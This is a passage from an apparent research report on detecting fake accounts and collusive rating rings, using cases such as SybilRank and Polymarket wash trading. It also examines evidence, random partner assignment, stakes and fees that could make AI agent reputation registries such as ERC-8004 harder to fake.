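A ring that spreads its entries thinly may still have few dealings with outsiders. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes SybilRank, which uses this scarcity of links to find fake accounts on a social network. The operator checks a few accounts by hand and divides all the trust in the network among them. At each step, every account passes its trust to its friends in equal shares. The process stops before much trust has crossed the few friendships between real people and fakes, the same bottleneck that limits maximum flow. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

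The division stops a ring from gaining by adding friendships among its own members. EigenTrust lacks this protection. In a simulation in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007), 50 invented accounts more than doubled their owner's EigenTrust score.

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Staff inspected samples from the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Above that point, the share fell abruptly to about half and then to a tenth, because fakes with many real friends rank higher. By comparison, only about 5% of the accounts that users had reported were fake.

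Fakes can therefore escape detection by befriending real users. In one of the simulations, 5,000 fakes had only 1,500 friendships with real users in total, yet a random real user ranked above a random fake just 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A later system, Íntegro, also predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes. Boshmaf (2016) reports that its precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's. Since precision can't exceed 100%, SybilRank's must have been 10% or less where the gap was widest.

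Cao and colleagues left out very recent users because newcomers have few friends and look like fakes. Their method would therefore work poorly in a young registry where most rated agents have a single reviewer, because nearly everyone there looks like a newcomer.

### Signs of common control

The first-funder test that flagged most ERC-8004 reviewers checks directly for a shared owner, and payments after the first can strengthen the evidence. On Polymarket, Sirolly and colleagues traced a network of 1,028 accounts back to one that had sent about 5,000 digital dollars to each of six others within four hours. The network traded $407 million and lost $511 in total. Independent gamblers would be very unlikely to finish so close to even. *Beyond the Surface* (2023) likewise found many more suspicious NFT trades after adding links between wallets to sales records.

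Exchanges hide the source of money here too. The account at the top of the Polymarket network was funded through two of them, and its money could not be traced further back. Shared internet addresses, servers or signing keys can also reveal a common owner, but separate keys are free, and Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos (2017) note in *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes* that fraudsters buy dedicated internet addresses. A shared server is weak evidence anyway, because a hosting company may run agents for thousands of unrelated customers.

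Hired reviewers' accounts have no common funder to trace, but one worker may run dozens of them. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) links accounts that have reviewed the same apps, splits the resulting graph where links are sparsest, and attributes each dense piece to one worker. A worker can avoid being identified this way by never using the same accounts together twice, but that again means buying more accounts.

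### Timing, repeated values and text

Wash-trading rings often sell soon after buying. Among the Polymarket accounts that looked most like wash traders and had sold out of a position at least once, 44% typically did so within a minute of buying, compared with 6% of ordinary accounts. But speed alone proves little. Sirolly and colleagues mention that two of the largest traders on Intrade, an older betting exchange, closed more than half of their positions within the same second to profit from price differences between contracts.

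Accounts created together are also suspicious. One Polymarket trader dealt with 1,811 accounts that were all created in less than 18 minutes. *HoloScope* (2017) combines sudden bursts of activity with graph structure, and identified labelled fakes on the Chinese microblog Weibo more accurately than the methods it was compared with. An owner of fake accounts can avoid both signs by spreading the work over months.

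Repeated values are even easier to avoid, since a few random numbers would disguise them. Sirolly and colleagues searched for groups of at least four accounts that passed shares around in nearly equal amounts, and found that these groups accounted for 4.7% of all shares traded. In a rating registry, the equivalent is a group of accounts that gives almost everybody 70.

Text is probably the weakest signal. Hooi and colleagues note that spammers can choose their words to avoid detection, whereas a false review always adds a link to the graph of reviews. Text is most useful when a ring hasn't tried to disguise it. For example, more than 43,000 Polymarket accounts in one ring had names made of ten jumbled letters, such as "vOWdcRhNQl". A ring can easily use a language model to generate plausible names and varied reviews. Even a perfect test for machine-written text would not identify false reviews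 in a registry for agents, because honest agents' reviews are also machine-written.

### The Polymarket method, step by step

Sirolly and colleagues combined two of these signals, quick selling and a closed circle of partners. On Polymarket, people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A wash trader usually wants to reuse the money right away, so they sell their shares before the outcome is known. Many honest traders also sell early, but they sell to whoever is buying, while wash traders deal mainly with other accounts that sell out quickly.

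The first step gives every account an initial score, which is the share of its total trading that took place in markets where it sold out. An account counts as having sold out of a market if its holding there ever fell by at least 99.5% from its peak. Scores range from 0 for an account that always waits for the outcome to 1 for an account that always sells out.

The second step brings in the trading partners:

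new score = ½ × (initial score + partners' average score, weighted by volume)

The method repeats this for all accounts until the scores settle, which took 12 rounds on the Polymarket data.

Suppose accounts A and B always sell out and trade only with each other. Both start at 1 and stay there, because ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. A professional dealer, M, also starts at 1 and always sells out, but trades only with ordinary gamblers. The gamblers hold their shares to the end and trade only with M. After one round, M and the gamblers all score 0.5. After two, M has 0.75 and the gamblers 0.25. The scores settle at two thirds for M and one third for the gamblers. M scores lower than A and B only because of its choice of trading partners.

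The third step sets a threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market. For each candidate threshold, the method looks at all trading that involves at least one account scoring above it and calculates the share that was with accounts below it. A good threshold keeps this spillover small, because accounts in a ring trade with each other. If no threshold brings the spillover down to 10%, the method flags nothing in that market. Otherwise it flags every trade in which both accounts score above the chosen threshold.

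The method flagged 24.2% of all shares traded on Polymarket between November 2022 and October 2025. A stricter threshold of 0.99 everywhere gives 18.0%, and a looser one of 0.9 gives 29.2%. These estimates count shares rather than dollars, and rings often traded shares that cost a tenth of a cent. The weekly proportion peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October. Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not verify identities, and many users hoped it would later reward past trading with free tokens.

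The researchers also used money transfers, similar names and trading habits to identify 18 rings. The table shows what share of the trading each method flagged in six of these rings.

| Ring | Accounts | Network method | Loop method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "zhongxin" | 492 | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| "Fantasy" | 514 | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| "Anon" | 5,238 | 96.3% | 19.2% |
| "TenChar" | 43,011 | 90.9% | 0.1% |
| "TwoTrade" | 890 | 8.7% | 72.2% |
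| "monasa" | 1,816 | 0.0% | 30.0% |

The network method is clearly better on the large, irregular rings, but the comparison favours it because the researchers found some of those rings by adding accounts that traded almost exclusively with known members, which is close to what the method measures. The "zhongxin" result is more convincing because money transfers also link those accounts. The last two rows show that the older method is still useful alongside the broader one. "TwoTrade" sometimes failed to complete its three-way trades, and the shares it was left holding lowered its scores. The central account of "monasa" always kept at least 3,000 shares while it traded thousands more back and forth.

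### What the error rates leave out

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need to know which entries are false. This ground truth hardly exists for rings, so Sirolly and colleagues call their figures estimates. Their method flagged nothing in the market on whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 election, because no threshold met the spillover limit. The research firm Chaos Labs had concluded that about a third of the trading on that election was probably false, and nobody has the records to determine which result is more accurate.

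Researchers use several substitutes for a complete list of fakes. Some plant their own, as Hooi and colleagues did, but a planted ring behaves as the researchers imagine a ring would. Others use lists of accounts that a platform has already identified. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014), for example, relied on ground truth from the Chinese network Renren. Leaks occasionally provide better evidence. Leaked records from the failed bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox showed that trades with the same account on both sides made up 1.4% of its volume, but these are the crudest wash trades, and the records can't be used to identify subtler ones.

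Testing a detector against a list of past bans overstates the share of ring members it catches. Suppose a registry has 500 ring members and the operator has banned 200 of them. A new detector catches 190 of the 200, and its designers report a success rate of 95%. The other 300 escaped the ban because they were better hidden, and the detector catches only 60 of them. Its real success rate is 250 out of 500, or 50%. The designers will also overstate its false accusations, because they will count the 60 unbanned ring members it caught as mistakes.

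Manual inspection has similar limits. FRAUDAR found a block in a 2009 copy of Twitter's network in which 4,031 accounts followed 4,313 others, with 68% of all possible links present. Hooi and colleagues had people label a sample of accounts without knowing which ones the algorithm had picked. The labelers classed 57% of the sampled followers as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of accounts outside the block with similar numbers of followers. The difference is good evidence that the block was unusual, but the profiles of the remaining 43% don't show whether they are innocent users or careful fakes.

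Finding the cases a detector missed takes separate work. At Tuenti, Cao and colleagues sampled users from the whole network, which let them estimate how many fakes SybilRank had missed, but the company kept the number confidential. They also cite an experiment in which other researchers put their own fake accounts on Facebook. Facebook's automated system detected only 20% of them, and almost all of those after users had reported them.

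### Why half of the accused may be innocent

Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many honest raters if rings are rare. Suppose 5% of 10,000 raters belong to rings, and a detector catches 90% of ring members but also flags 5% of honest raters. It would flag 450 of the 500 ring members and 475 of the 9,500 honest raters, so only 49% of the 925 flagged raters would belong to rings.

The result depends heavily on how common rings are, even though the detector stays the same:

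| Raters in rings | Guilty and flagged | Honest and flagged | Share of flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A detector that performs well in a marketplace with many rings may therefore be unsuitable for one with few. Reducing false alarms helps most. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest raters instead of 5%, about 90% of the raters flagged in the original example would be ring members. But a stricter threshold usually misses more ring members.

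Requiring a second signal also reduces false alarms. If the second signal had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 405 ring members and about 24 honest raters would fail both tests, so 94% of those accused would be guilty. Real signals are seldom independent, however. Customers of one wallet company may share a first funder, a server and a daily schedule, so even honest ones would fail tests for all three. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* applied three further tests to its suspected cases of wash trading and found strong evidence in 31% of them, though the other 69% may also have been wash trading.

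The acceptable error rate depends on how the flags are used. Expelling all 925 flagged raters would punish 475 honest people. A reader who ignores their ratings instead loses the ratings of one honest rater in twenty, while the share of ring members among the remaining raters falls from 5% to 0.6%. Tuenti's staff reviewed the suspicious accounts before suspending anyone, and Cao and colleagues estimate that checking 200,000 of them takes about 570 hours. A public registry without an operator has no staff to do these checks.

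### Rings that know the rules

Once a rule is public, a ring can calculate how to escape it. If the members trade only with one another and all have the same initial score, the second step of the Polymarket method leaves that score unchanged. They can bring the score below 0.8 by always keeping 1% of their shares in markets that make up more than a fifth of their trading, because the method counts only a 99.5% fall in holdings. If some members keep "yes" shares and others keep as many "no" shares, the ring as a whole takes no risk and only ties up a little money.

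The ring could also trade more with strangers. If every member did just over 5% of its trading in a market with low-scoring outsiders, the spillover would pass 10%, and the method would flag none of the ring's trades there. This is more expensive than keeping a few shares, because the ring trades at market prices and may lose money.

Sirolly and colleagues expect such changes and suggest other starting scores, such as how little money an account ties up for each share it trades. They can't say whether wash trading really fell in mid-2025. Polymarket may have taken effective measures against it, or the rings may have stopped selling all their shares or started trading with outsiders too.

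Keeping the rule secret would slow this adaptation, but then honest participants couldn't check why they were flagged. A ring can also learn a secret rule by trial and error if the marketplace promptly removes the entries it detects, because each removal shows what the rule catches. Removing entries in batches after a delay reveals less.

Investigators can test a permanent log with methods that didn't exist when the entries were written. A ring that learns of a new test can change its future entries but not its old ones. FRAUDAR found its Twitter block in seven-year-old data, and many of the accounts were still advertising services that sold followers. Sirolly and colleagues could apply a new method to every Polymarket trade since November 2022. Their method scores an account on its whole history, so a ring might try to dilute its old entries with honest dealings, but an investigator can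 rerun the method on only the entries before a chosen date.

Later analysis can use only what the log recorded. Polymarket matches orders on its own computers and writes only the completed trades to the blockchain, so an outsider can't see whether two accounts placed matching orders a moment apart. A better detection method may also arrive only after the accounts' owner has collected the rewards, as happened on LooksRare.

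## What evidence would show that a recorded interaction was genuine?

A marketplace could require evidence before it accepts an entry, rather than wait for signs that the entry is false. The evidence would have to show that the interaction took place as described and that the parties were independent of each other. Most of the evidence that engineers have proposed for AI agents concerns the interaction and doesn't establish that the parties were independent.

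### Proof of payment

In the example in Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the payment reference in a rating's attached file lists the paying address, the receiving address, the blockchain and the code of the transaction. A careful reader would look up the transaction and check that:

- the reviewer paid the agent's own wallet;
- the amount suits the job;
- the payment came before the rating;
- no other rating cites the same payment.

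The registry makes none of these checks, and Xiong and colleagues found that hardly any ratings cite a payment. Even a real payment may not show which agent was involved, because an owner may use one wallet for several agents.

Suppose A pays B $50 for a translation that nobody made. B sends the money to a third account, which returns it to A, and A's rating cites the original payment. The rating passes every check above. It costs the ring about a third of a cent, assuming the median cost of a rating on Base and transfers that cost as little as those in the largest internal x402 group. An investigator might follow the money back to A, but B can make that harder by waiting a month and returning it through an exchange.

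Proof of payment works better against false attacks. Someone filing forty bad ratings against a rival that charges $50 a job would have to pay the rival $2,000, and the rival has no reason to give the money back.

The requirement would also exclude some honest reviewers. Customers of free services have no payment to cite. In *ERC-8004*, the standard's discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer says that when a regulated custodian holds a firm's money, the custodian's key signs the payment, so the ledger doesn't connect it to the firm's agent.

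### Receipts from the service that received the request

An agent's work often involves outside services, such as a freight company's booking system, and these could confirm what the agent did. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service signs the record instead of the agent or its operator. It works in five steps:

1. The agent calls the service and presents a signed authorisation, which contains its owner's public encryption key.
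2. The service carries out the request or refuses it. It then writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and signs the encrypted version with its own key.
4. The service sends the receipt to a public log whose checkpoints independent witnesses also sign.
5. The owner searches the log for a hash of the authorisation, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

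The agent can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's key. Receipts also need little storage and computing time. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a receipt took up less than half a kilobyte and about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to a log.

Sello helps owners check their own agents, but a stranger judging B can see which service signed a receipt and can't read its contents. B's owner would have to disclose the contents and could reveal only the flattering receipts.

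A service that is colluding with the agent can sign a receipt for anything. Figuera accepts that a single receipt can't reveal this and assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest. Figuera's only remedy is to compare receipts from several independent services. A real freight booking might produce receipts from a carrier, an insurer and a customs broker. To get those receipts, a ring of colluders that doesn't control these services would have to make the booking and perhaps pay to cancel it. But the ring could stage a translation without involving anyone else. Even an honest carrier's receipt doesn't show whether the customer who ordered the booking was independent of the agent that made it.

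Services also have little reason to sign receipts now, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. One suggestion is for payment systems to pay only services that issue signed receipts.

### Repeating the task

If B claims to have sorted a list, anyone with the original list can sort it again and compare the results. This exposes an entry for work that B never did or did wrongly. The check only works for tasks that give the same result each time and are safe to repeat. A language model may translate the same text differently the second time, and repeating a freight booking would book the freight twice.

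Repeating every large computation would take too much computing power, so some systems do it only in a dispute. AgentChain's developers describe such a system in the *ERC-8004* thread. The customer deposits the price, the worker deposits collateral and submits a result, and anyone has at least 24 hours to challenge it. The worker and the challenger agree on where the computation started but disagree on where it ended. They divide it into eight parts, find the first part on which their results differ, and divide that part in the same way until a single step remains. Eleven rounds are enough for four billion steps, since 8 to the power of 11 is about 8.6 billion. A program on the blockchain then carries out the disputed step, and whoever was wrong loses their deposit.

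A ring can pass this test by doing the work. If B sorts A's list correctly, A has no complaint, and a suspicious outsider who challenges the result loses a deposit. Rechecking a random sample of finished jobs has the same limitation, because it only makes the ring do the computing, and sorting a list takes very little.

Repeating a task also means showing the input to whoever repeats it. A medical or legal customer might not agree to that.

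### Proofs that a stated program ran

Secure hardware can keep the input private. A special area of the processor loads the program, computes its hash and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the program's output carries this signed hash, a reader can compare it with the hash of the published code to confirm which program produced the output. Marlin, a company that rents out such hardware, says that the host machine's operator can neither change the program nor read its data. The reader has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware's defences. A developer at Sparsity reports in the *ERC-8004* thread that checking the evidence on a blockchain can easily exceed the limit on the computing a transaction may use, and recommends checking many proofs together off the blockchain.

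A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. B's software runs the program and produces a proof, which anyone can check against the published program and the output without seeing the private input. If the output came from a different program, B has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes. But producing a proof usually takes far more computing than running the program.

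Both methods provide good evidence against invented work. If A and B claim that a particular model translated a contract when nobody ran it, they can't supply the proof. But they can run the model on any contract, get a valid proof and throw the translation away. The proof shows that the program did the work, but not that anybody wanted it. It also doesn't show that the translation was good, unless the program includes a sound test of quality.

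### The validation registry

ERC-8004 proposed a third registry for checks of this kind. It was meant to let the evidence required increase with the value at risk, so that a customer could rely on ratings when ordering a pizza but ask for stronger evidence before accepting a medical diagnosis.

The agent's owner or an authorised operator can have a job checked by filing a request that names a validator and links to the job's inputs and outputs. The validator might repeat the task, check a zero-knowledge proof or examine evidence from secure hardware. It responds with a number from 0 (the work failed) to 100 (the work passed), which it can revise later.

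The owner chooses the validator, so B's owner can name an accomplice who gives everything a score of 100. The registry lets readers count only the answers of validators they trust, but they still have to decide which validators to trust, just as they do with reviewers.

The registry doesn't appear to have opened for real use. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), last updated in late April, lists it as running only on test networks while a working group finished the procedure for secure hardware. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had brought ERC-8004 to its own blockchain, but only the identity and reputation registries. AgentChain has connected its dispute system to the planned registry, also on a test network.

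### Accounts tied to a verified principal

None of this evidence shows who controls A and B. A verifier could check this directly by examining a company's registration papers, then sign a credential for each of the company's agents. If A and B carry credentials from the same company, a marketplace can ignore their ratings of each other.

ERC-8226, a draft standard that its developers present in the *ERC-8004* thread, links agents to verified principals so that a principal can authorize an agent to move regulated assets, within a time limit and up to a set amount. The authority stays with the agent's number even if a custodian changes the key that signs its payments. A reputation registry could use the same link to group agents by principal.

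If these links were published, a competitor could read from the log which suppliers a firm uses, how often and at what price. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, lists the permanent public record of who dealt with whom as the first weakness of ERC-8004.

However, a marketplace needs to know only whether two accounts belong to the same principal, not the principal's name. A principal could hold a secret that the verifier has approved, and compute a code from the secret and the marketplace's name. All the principal's accounts on that marketplace would then show the same code, but the principal's code on another marketplace would look unrelated. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the secret is on the approved list without revealing which entry it is. The marketplace could still link all of the principal's dealings on its own site,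 and one careless disclosure would attach the principal's name to them.

### Proof of personhood

Company credentials don't help much where anyone can register ten companies cheaply. Proof of personhood limits each living person to one credential. World ID does this by scanning a person's iris and checking that it isn't already registered. Other systems require people to attend small meetings at the same time, or to solve puzzles in the same two minutes, so that one person can't easily take part twice.

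Each method excludes some honest people. Scanners aren't available everywhere, puzzles are difficult for people with poor sight, and many people lack identity documents or can't attend a meeting at the required time. Biometric systems also make more mistakes as they grow. Suppose a scanner wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. In a system with ten million members, a newcomer would match ten strangers on average and would almost certainly be rejected as a duplicate. The theft of a biometric database would cause lasting harm because people can't change their irises.

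The limit of one credential per person doesn't suit agents well either, because a firm may have good reason to run a thousand of them. The marketplace would have to limit how much each principal contributes to a score rather than how many agents it runs.

A ring can get around the limit by renting identities. The owner of the 200 agents in the earlier example would need 200 people. If each rented out a credential for $5, the owner would pay $1,000, four times the estimated cost of the computing and ratings for three months of staged jobs. That would deter an owner planning a small fraud, but not one who expects to steal $5,000. The $5 is an assumption, though brushing on Taobao shows that people will lend their accounts for under 40 cents an order. Frequent meetings or fresh scans would raise the rent, because the person would have to turn up each time, but they would also inconvenience everyone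 else.

Identity checks do nothing against a ring of separate firms, since each can present accurate credentials. The marketplace can make such a ring harder to run by not letting firms choose their trading partners.

### Assigned counterparties

Suppose a colluding ring holds 2% of the accounts that could serve as its members' partners. If members choose whom to deal with, they can make every recorded deal with another member. If the marketplace assigns partners at random, only about one deal in fifty will be with another member, so a member would need about 1,000 deals to get 20 entries from confederates and would have to serve outsiders in the other 980.

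The table assumes that outsiders rate the ring's work 3 out of 5 on average, while members rate one another 5.

| Ring's share of eligible partners | Deals needed for 20 entries from confederates | Deals with outsiders | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 980 | 3.04 |
| 10% | 200 | 180 | 3.20 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 4.00 |

When A and B could choose each other as partners, twenty top ratings from A raised B's average from 3.0 to 4.7. If partners are assigned at random, a ring that makes up 2% of them gains almost nothing, even if its members belong to different principals and have never shared a funder, a server or a bank account.

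Random assignment protects less as the ring's share of eligible partners grows, so invented accounts still need to be limited. If the ring controls 200 of 10,000 eligible partners, it can reach half by opening 9,600 more accounts. That is easy where accounts cost a fraction of a cent and very hard where each requires a different person.

If declining a drawn partner has no consequences, members can keep drawing until they meet a confederate, which takes about fifty attempts. The marketplace therefore has to record refusals and count them, or charge for them. It should also log each draw before the job begins, so readers can confirm that the parties didn't choose each other. Nobody, including the company that runs the marketplace, should be able to predict or repeat the draw.

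### The auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested random assignment where money was at stake. Industrial plants there had to submit pollution audits by private firms, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the rules:

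- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, not from the plant.
- A second team measured the pollution again at some of the plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

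This is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when they don't depend on the firms they judge. It doesn't show how much random assignment would have achieved alone, because the researchers also changed how auditors were paid and added the second measurements. Those changes matter because a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. A seller on an agent marketplace could likewise offer an assigned customer a refund for a top rating. The second team in Gujarat also had something physical to measure. A false verdict on a translation is harder to prove, because two honest judges may well disagree about it.

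### Where a marketplace could assign partners

Random assignment suits work that many agents can do equally well at a standard price, such as labelling images, running software tests, looking up web pages or supplying computing power. A marketplace that already sends each request to whichever agent is free could choose at random instead with little loss. Random assignment is a poor fit for specialised work, because a customer with a Finnish patent to translate doesn't want a translator picked at random, and if only five agents are qualified, two colluding agents among them will often be matched.

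Customers also can't use what they have learned about sellers. Most of the Ethereum payments in the AgentValve study went to someone the sender had paid before, and many of those senders presumably had good reason to return. If customers can't choose a better seller, a good reputation no longer brings more work, and sellers have much less reason to earn one. The marketplace would have to reward good sellers in another way, perhaps with higher pay or a larger share of the draws.

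Assigning only the checker avoids most of these losses. The customer still chooses the translator, and the marketplace draws a third agent to check the work, paid a fixed fee from a common pool. ERC-8004's validation registry could work this way if validators were drawn at random instead of named by the agent's owner. The checker would expose a bad translation that a confederate had praised. It wouldn't expose a staged job that B had done well, because B could still choose the customer.

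A marketplace could also assign one job in ten and compute the public score from those jobs alone. Customers would still choose freely for the rest, and praise from chosen partners would no longer affect the score. But the score would be less precise, and new sellers would wait longer for a usable record. For a seller who satisfies 90% of customers, the typical error in the measured rate is about 3 percentage points after 100 ratings and more than 9 points after 10. The marketplace would also have to hide which jobs it had assigned, or sellers could save their best work for those and neglect the customers who had chosen them.

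## How large must a fee or stake be to deter fabrication?

A marketplace that lets customers choose their partners can still try to make false entries unprofitable. It can charge a fee on every deal, which a ring loses whether or not anyone notices the fraud. It can also require a stake, a deposit that it returns to participants who behave well and slashes (takes in whole or in part) after somebody proves misconduct. The fee or stake needed to deter a ring depends on how much the ring could gain and how likely the marketplace is to catch it.

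### The break-even condition

Suppose A and B stage n deals at a price of v each, and the marketplace keeps a share f of every price. The price itself stays with the pair, so the deals cost them only n × v × f. The false record later brings B an extra income of G. B has deposited a stake S, and the marketplace detects the fraud and takes the stake with probability d. On average, fabrication fails to pay if

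n × v × f + d × S > G

Fifty staged deals of $10 at a 3% fee cost the pair $15. If they stand to gain $500 and the chance of detection is 20%, the stake must exceed (500 − 15) ÷ 0.2 = $2,425 to deter them. Without a stake, the fee would have to be 100%, because the deals total only $500, the same as the gain.

An honest newcomer has to deposit the same amount, since the marketplace can't yet tell the newcomer from B. If the money could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the deposit costs the newcomer about $121 a year. At a profit of $2.50 per job, it takes 49 jobs to earn that back. The burden grows quickly as detection gets worse:

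| Chance of detection | Stake needed | Yearly cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $48,500 | $2,425 |
| 5% | $9,700 | $485 |
| 20% | $2,425 | $121 |
| 50% | $970 | $49 |
| 90% | $539 | $27 |

These figures assume that B keeps the $500 even after losing the stake. If the marketplace caught B only before the record brought in any money, B would gain only in the 80% of cases where it isn't caught, and a stake of $1,925 would be enough. B also loses interest on the stake while it is deposited. Counting a year of that interest in the original example lowers the required stake to $1,940.

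The chance of detection, d, is the hardest number to estimate without a full list of frauds. A marketplace that believes it catches 20% of rings but catches only 5% will ask for a quarter of the stake it needs. The chance also depends on how long the marketplace holds the stake. If B can withdraw it after a month, only frauds discovered within that month count towards d. Amazon took more than a month to make at least half of the deletions that He and colleagues recorded.

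### What a good record is worth

An experiment on eBay gives a rough idea of G. Harvard Magazine's *Integrity Has Its Price* describes how an established dealer in vintage postcards opened seven new accounts with no apparent link to him. He divided matched sets of cards between his old account and the new ones and auctioned them over 12 weeks. The old account's prices averaged 8.1% higher, and Zeckhauser, one of the researchers, estimated that this meant 12 to 13% more profit.

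At that premium, a new seller who expects $6,200 of sales would gain about $500 from an established seller's reputation. Fifty staged entries would probably bring in less, because the dealer's record was real. A seller who plans one large fraud can gain far more. If B expects to steal a $5,000 advance payment, the stake has to exceed $24,925.

Most AI agents in public registries have much less at stake so far. Xiong and colleagues found that the average agent on Base to which they could attribute payments had received $16.74, though the median was $0.70. If a ring could gain $16.74, a stake of about $84 would deter it at a 20% chance of detection, and would cost an honest agent about $4 a year. A marketplace can also limit G, as AgentValve does by capping how much money a ring can put at risk at once.

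### Why a flat score needs higher fees

In 2005, Bhattacharjee and Goel derived a condition under which transaction fees prevent ballot stuffing, which means adding false favourable ratings to raise a score. Their simplified model covers marketplaces like eBay, where a rating is either positive or negative, and relates the fee to the premium that a good reputation earns. According to *On bidder zones, cell phones and ballot stuffing*, the result holds only if the seller pays for each transaction.

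To deter a seller from faking one more sale, the fee must be at least as large as the extra income that the additional rating will bring. This works only if the money doesn't return to the seller or any accomplices. On LooksRare, wash traders paid a 2% fee and got back more than that in rewards.

eBay's score at the time added one point for each favourable rating, whatever the price, and confederates usually staged their sales for tiny sums. In the example, fifty entries bring in $500, so each is worth $10 to the ring. If A and B cut the price of a staged deal from $10 to 10 cents, the 3% fee falls to 0.3 cents and all fifty entries cost them 15 cents. A percentage fee would have to be 10,000% to stop them. A fixed fee of $10 per rating would also work, but it would take the entire price of an honest $10 job.

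Now suppose the score adds up the value of B's sales, and B needs $500 of recorded sales to earn the extra $500. Smaller deals no longer help, because A and B must pass $500 through the marketplace however they divide it, so a 3% fee always costs them $15. The fee that would deter them is still 100%, but choosing smaller deals no longer raises it.

A lower rate can work if the marketplace demands a longer record. At 3%, B would need to record $16,667 of sales before they brought in $500. An honest seller of $10 jobs would have to complete 1,667 of them to build the same record.

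Xiong and colleagues suggest giving more weight to ratings backed by larger settled payments. This would do little to deter a ring whose members pass the same $500 among themselves. The weight would have to increase with the unrecoverable fees the parties paid.

Traupman doubts that fees high enough to stop false ratings would be low enough to keep honest users. The arithmetic supports this doubt where ratings are valuable and jobs are small. A fee can deter fabrication more effectively where the reputation premium is small compared with the trade needed to earn it.

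### What newcomers pay when a fresh start is free

A fee on each deal doesn't stop a cheat from abandoning a damaged account and opening another. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved that if starting over is free, newcomers have to start at a disadvantage.

In their model, players meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate earn 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can change their names whenever they like.

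If names were permanent, players could punish a cheat in the next round, and this threat would keep nearly everyone cooperative. When names are free, the cheat can come back as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who cheat them some of the time.

Suppose one player in ten leaves each round, and an established player gains 1 point by cheating another. Cheating brings no net gain if a player who starts again as a newcomer loses about 1.11 points. The player has a 90% chance of still being around to take that loss, so the expected loss is 1 point. To make the loss this large, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings with them. A newcomer then earns slightly less than nothing in the first round, instead of 1 point.

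If a share α of players leaves each round, the average payoff per round is 1 − α ÷ (2 − α), or about 0.95 at α = 0.1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. For example, distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would help little, because in a large marketplace somebody cheats in nearly every round, if only by accident.

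Newcomers get worse terms than established traders in many real markets. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and when people trade cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation sends their card first.

A ring can avoid such dues if its members choose their own partners. A can treat B badly in a staged deal and B can accept it, but B's loss goes to A and so stays within the ring. Friedman and Resnick assume that players meet at random and that the public history is accurate, and they leave the reliability of players' own reports for others to study. On a marketplace where traders choose their partners, the dues must therefore go to someone outside the ring.

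Friedman and Resnick consider sharing entry fees equally among existing participants, so that honest people get most of their money back over time. However, someone who uses Sybil identities to control half the accounts would collect half the fees. The marketplace could instead keep the money or give it to charity, but then people who can't afford the fee stay out.

There may be no single fee that suits everyone. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a dollar matters a hundred times as much to a poor player as to a rich one. If players leave at the rate used above, a poor player can earn about 10 points over a lifetime on the marketplace and won't pay a fee worth more than that. The same fee costs a rich player only 0.1 points, and would have to be about eleven times as high to outweigh the 1 point a rich player can gain by cheating.

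They prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per marketplace. An intermediary checks that the person hasn't already received one, then signs the new pseudonym without seeing it. This removes the need for dues but requires some form of proof of personhood.

A small charge per account does little to deter fabrication where accounts earn rewards. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example in which a reward of 10 is divided equally among all accounts and each account costs 0.1. With three other accounts present, one account earns its owner 10 ÷ 4 − 0.1 = 2.4, and two earn 3.8. Profit peaks at about 6.8, with 14 accounts. A second account becomes unprofitable only when the cost per account reaches 1.5, which is 60% of an honest participant's share of 2.5.

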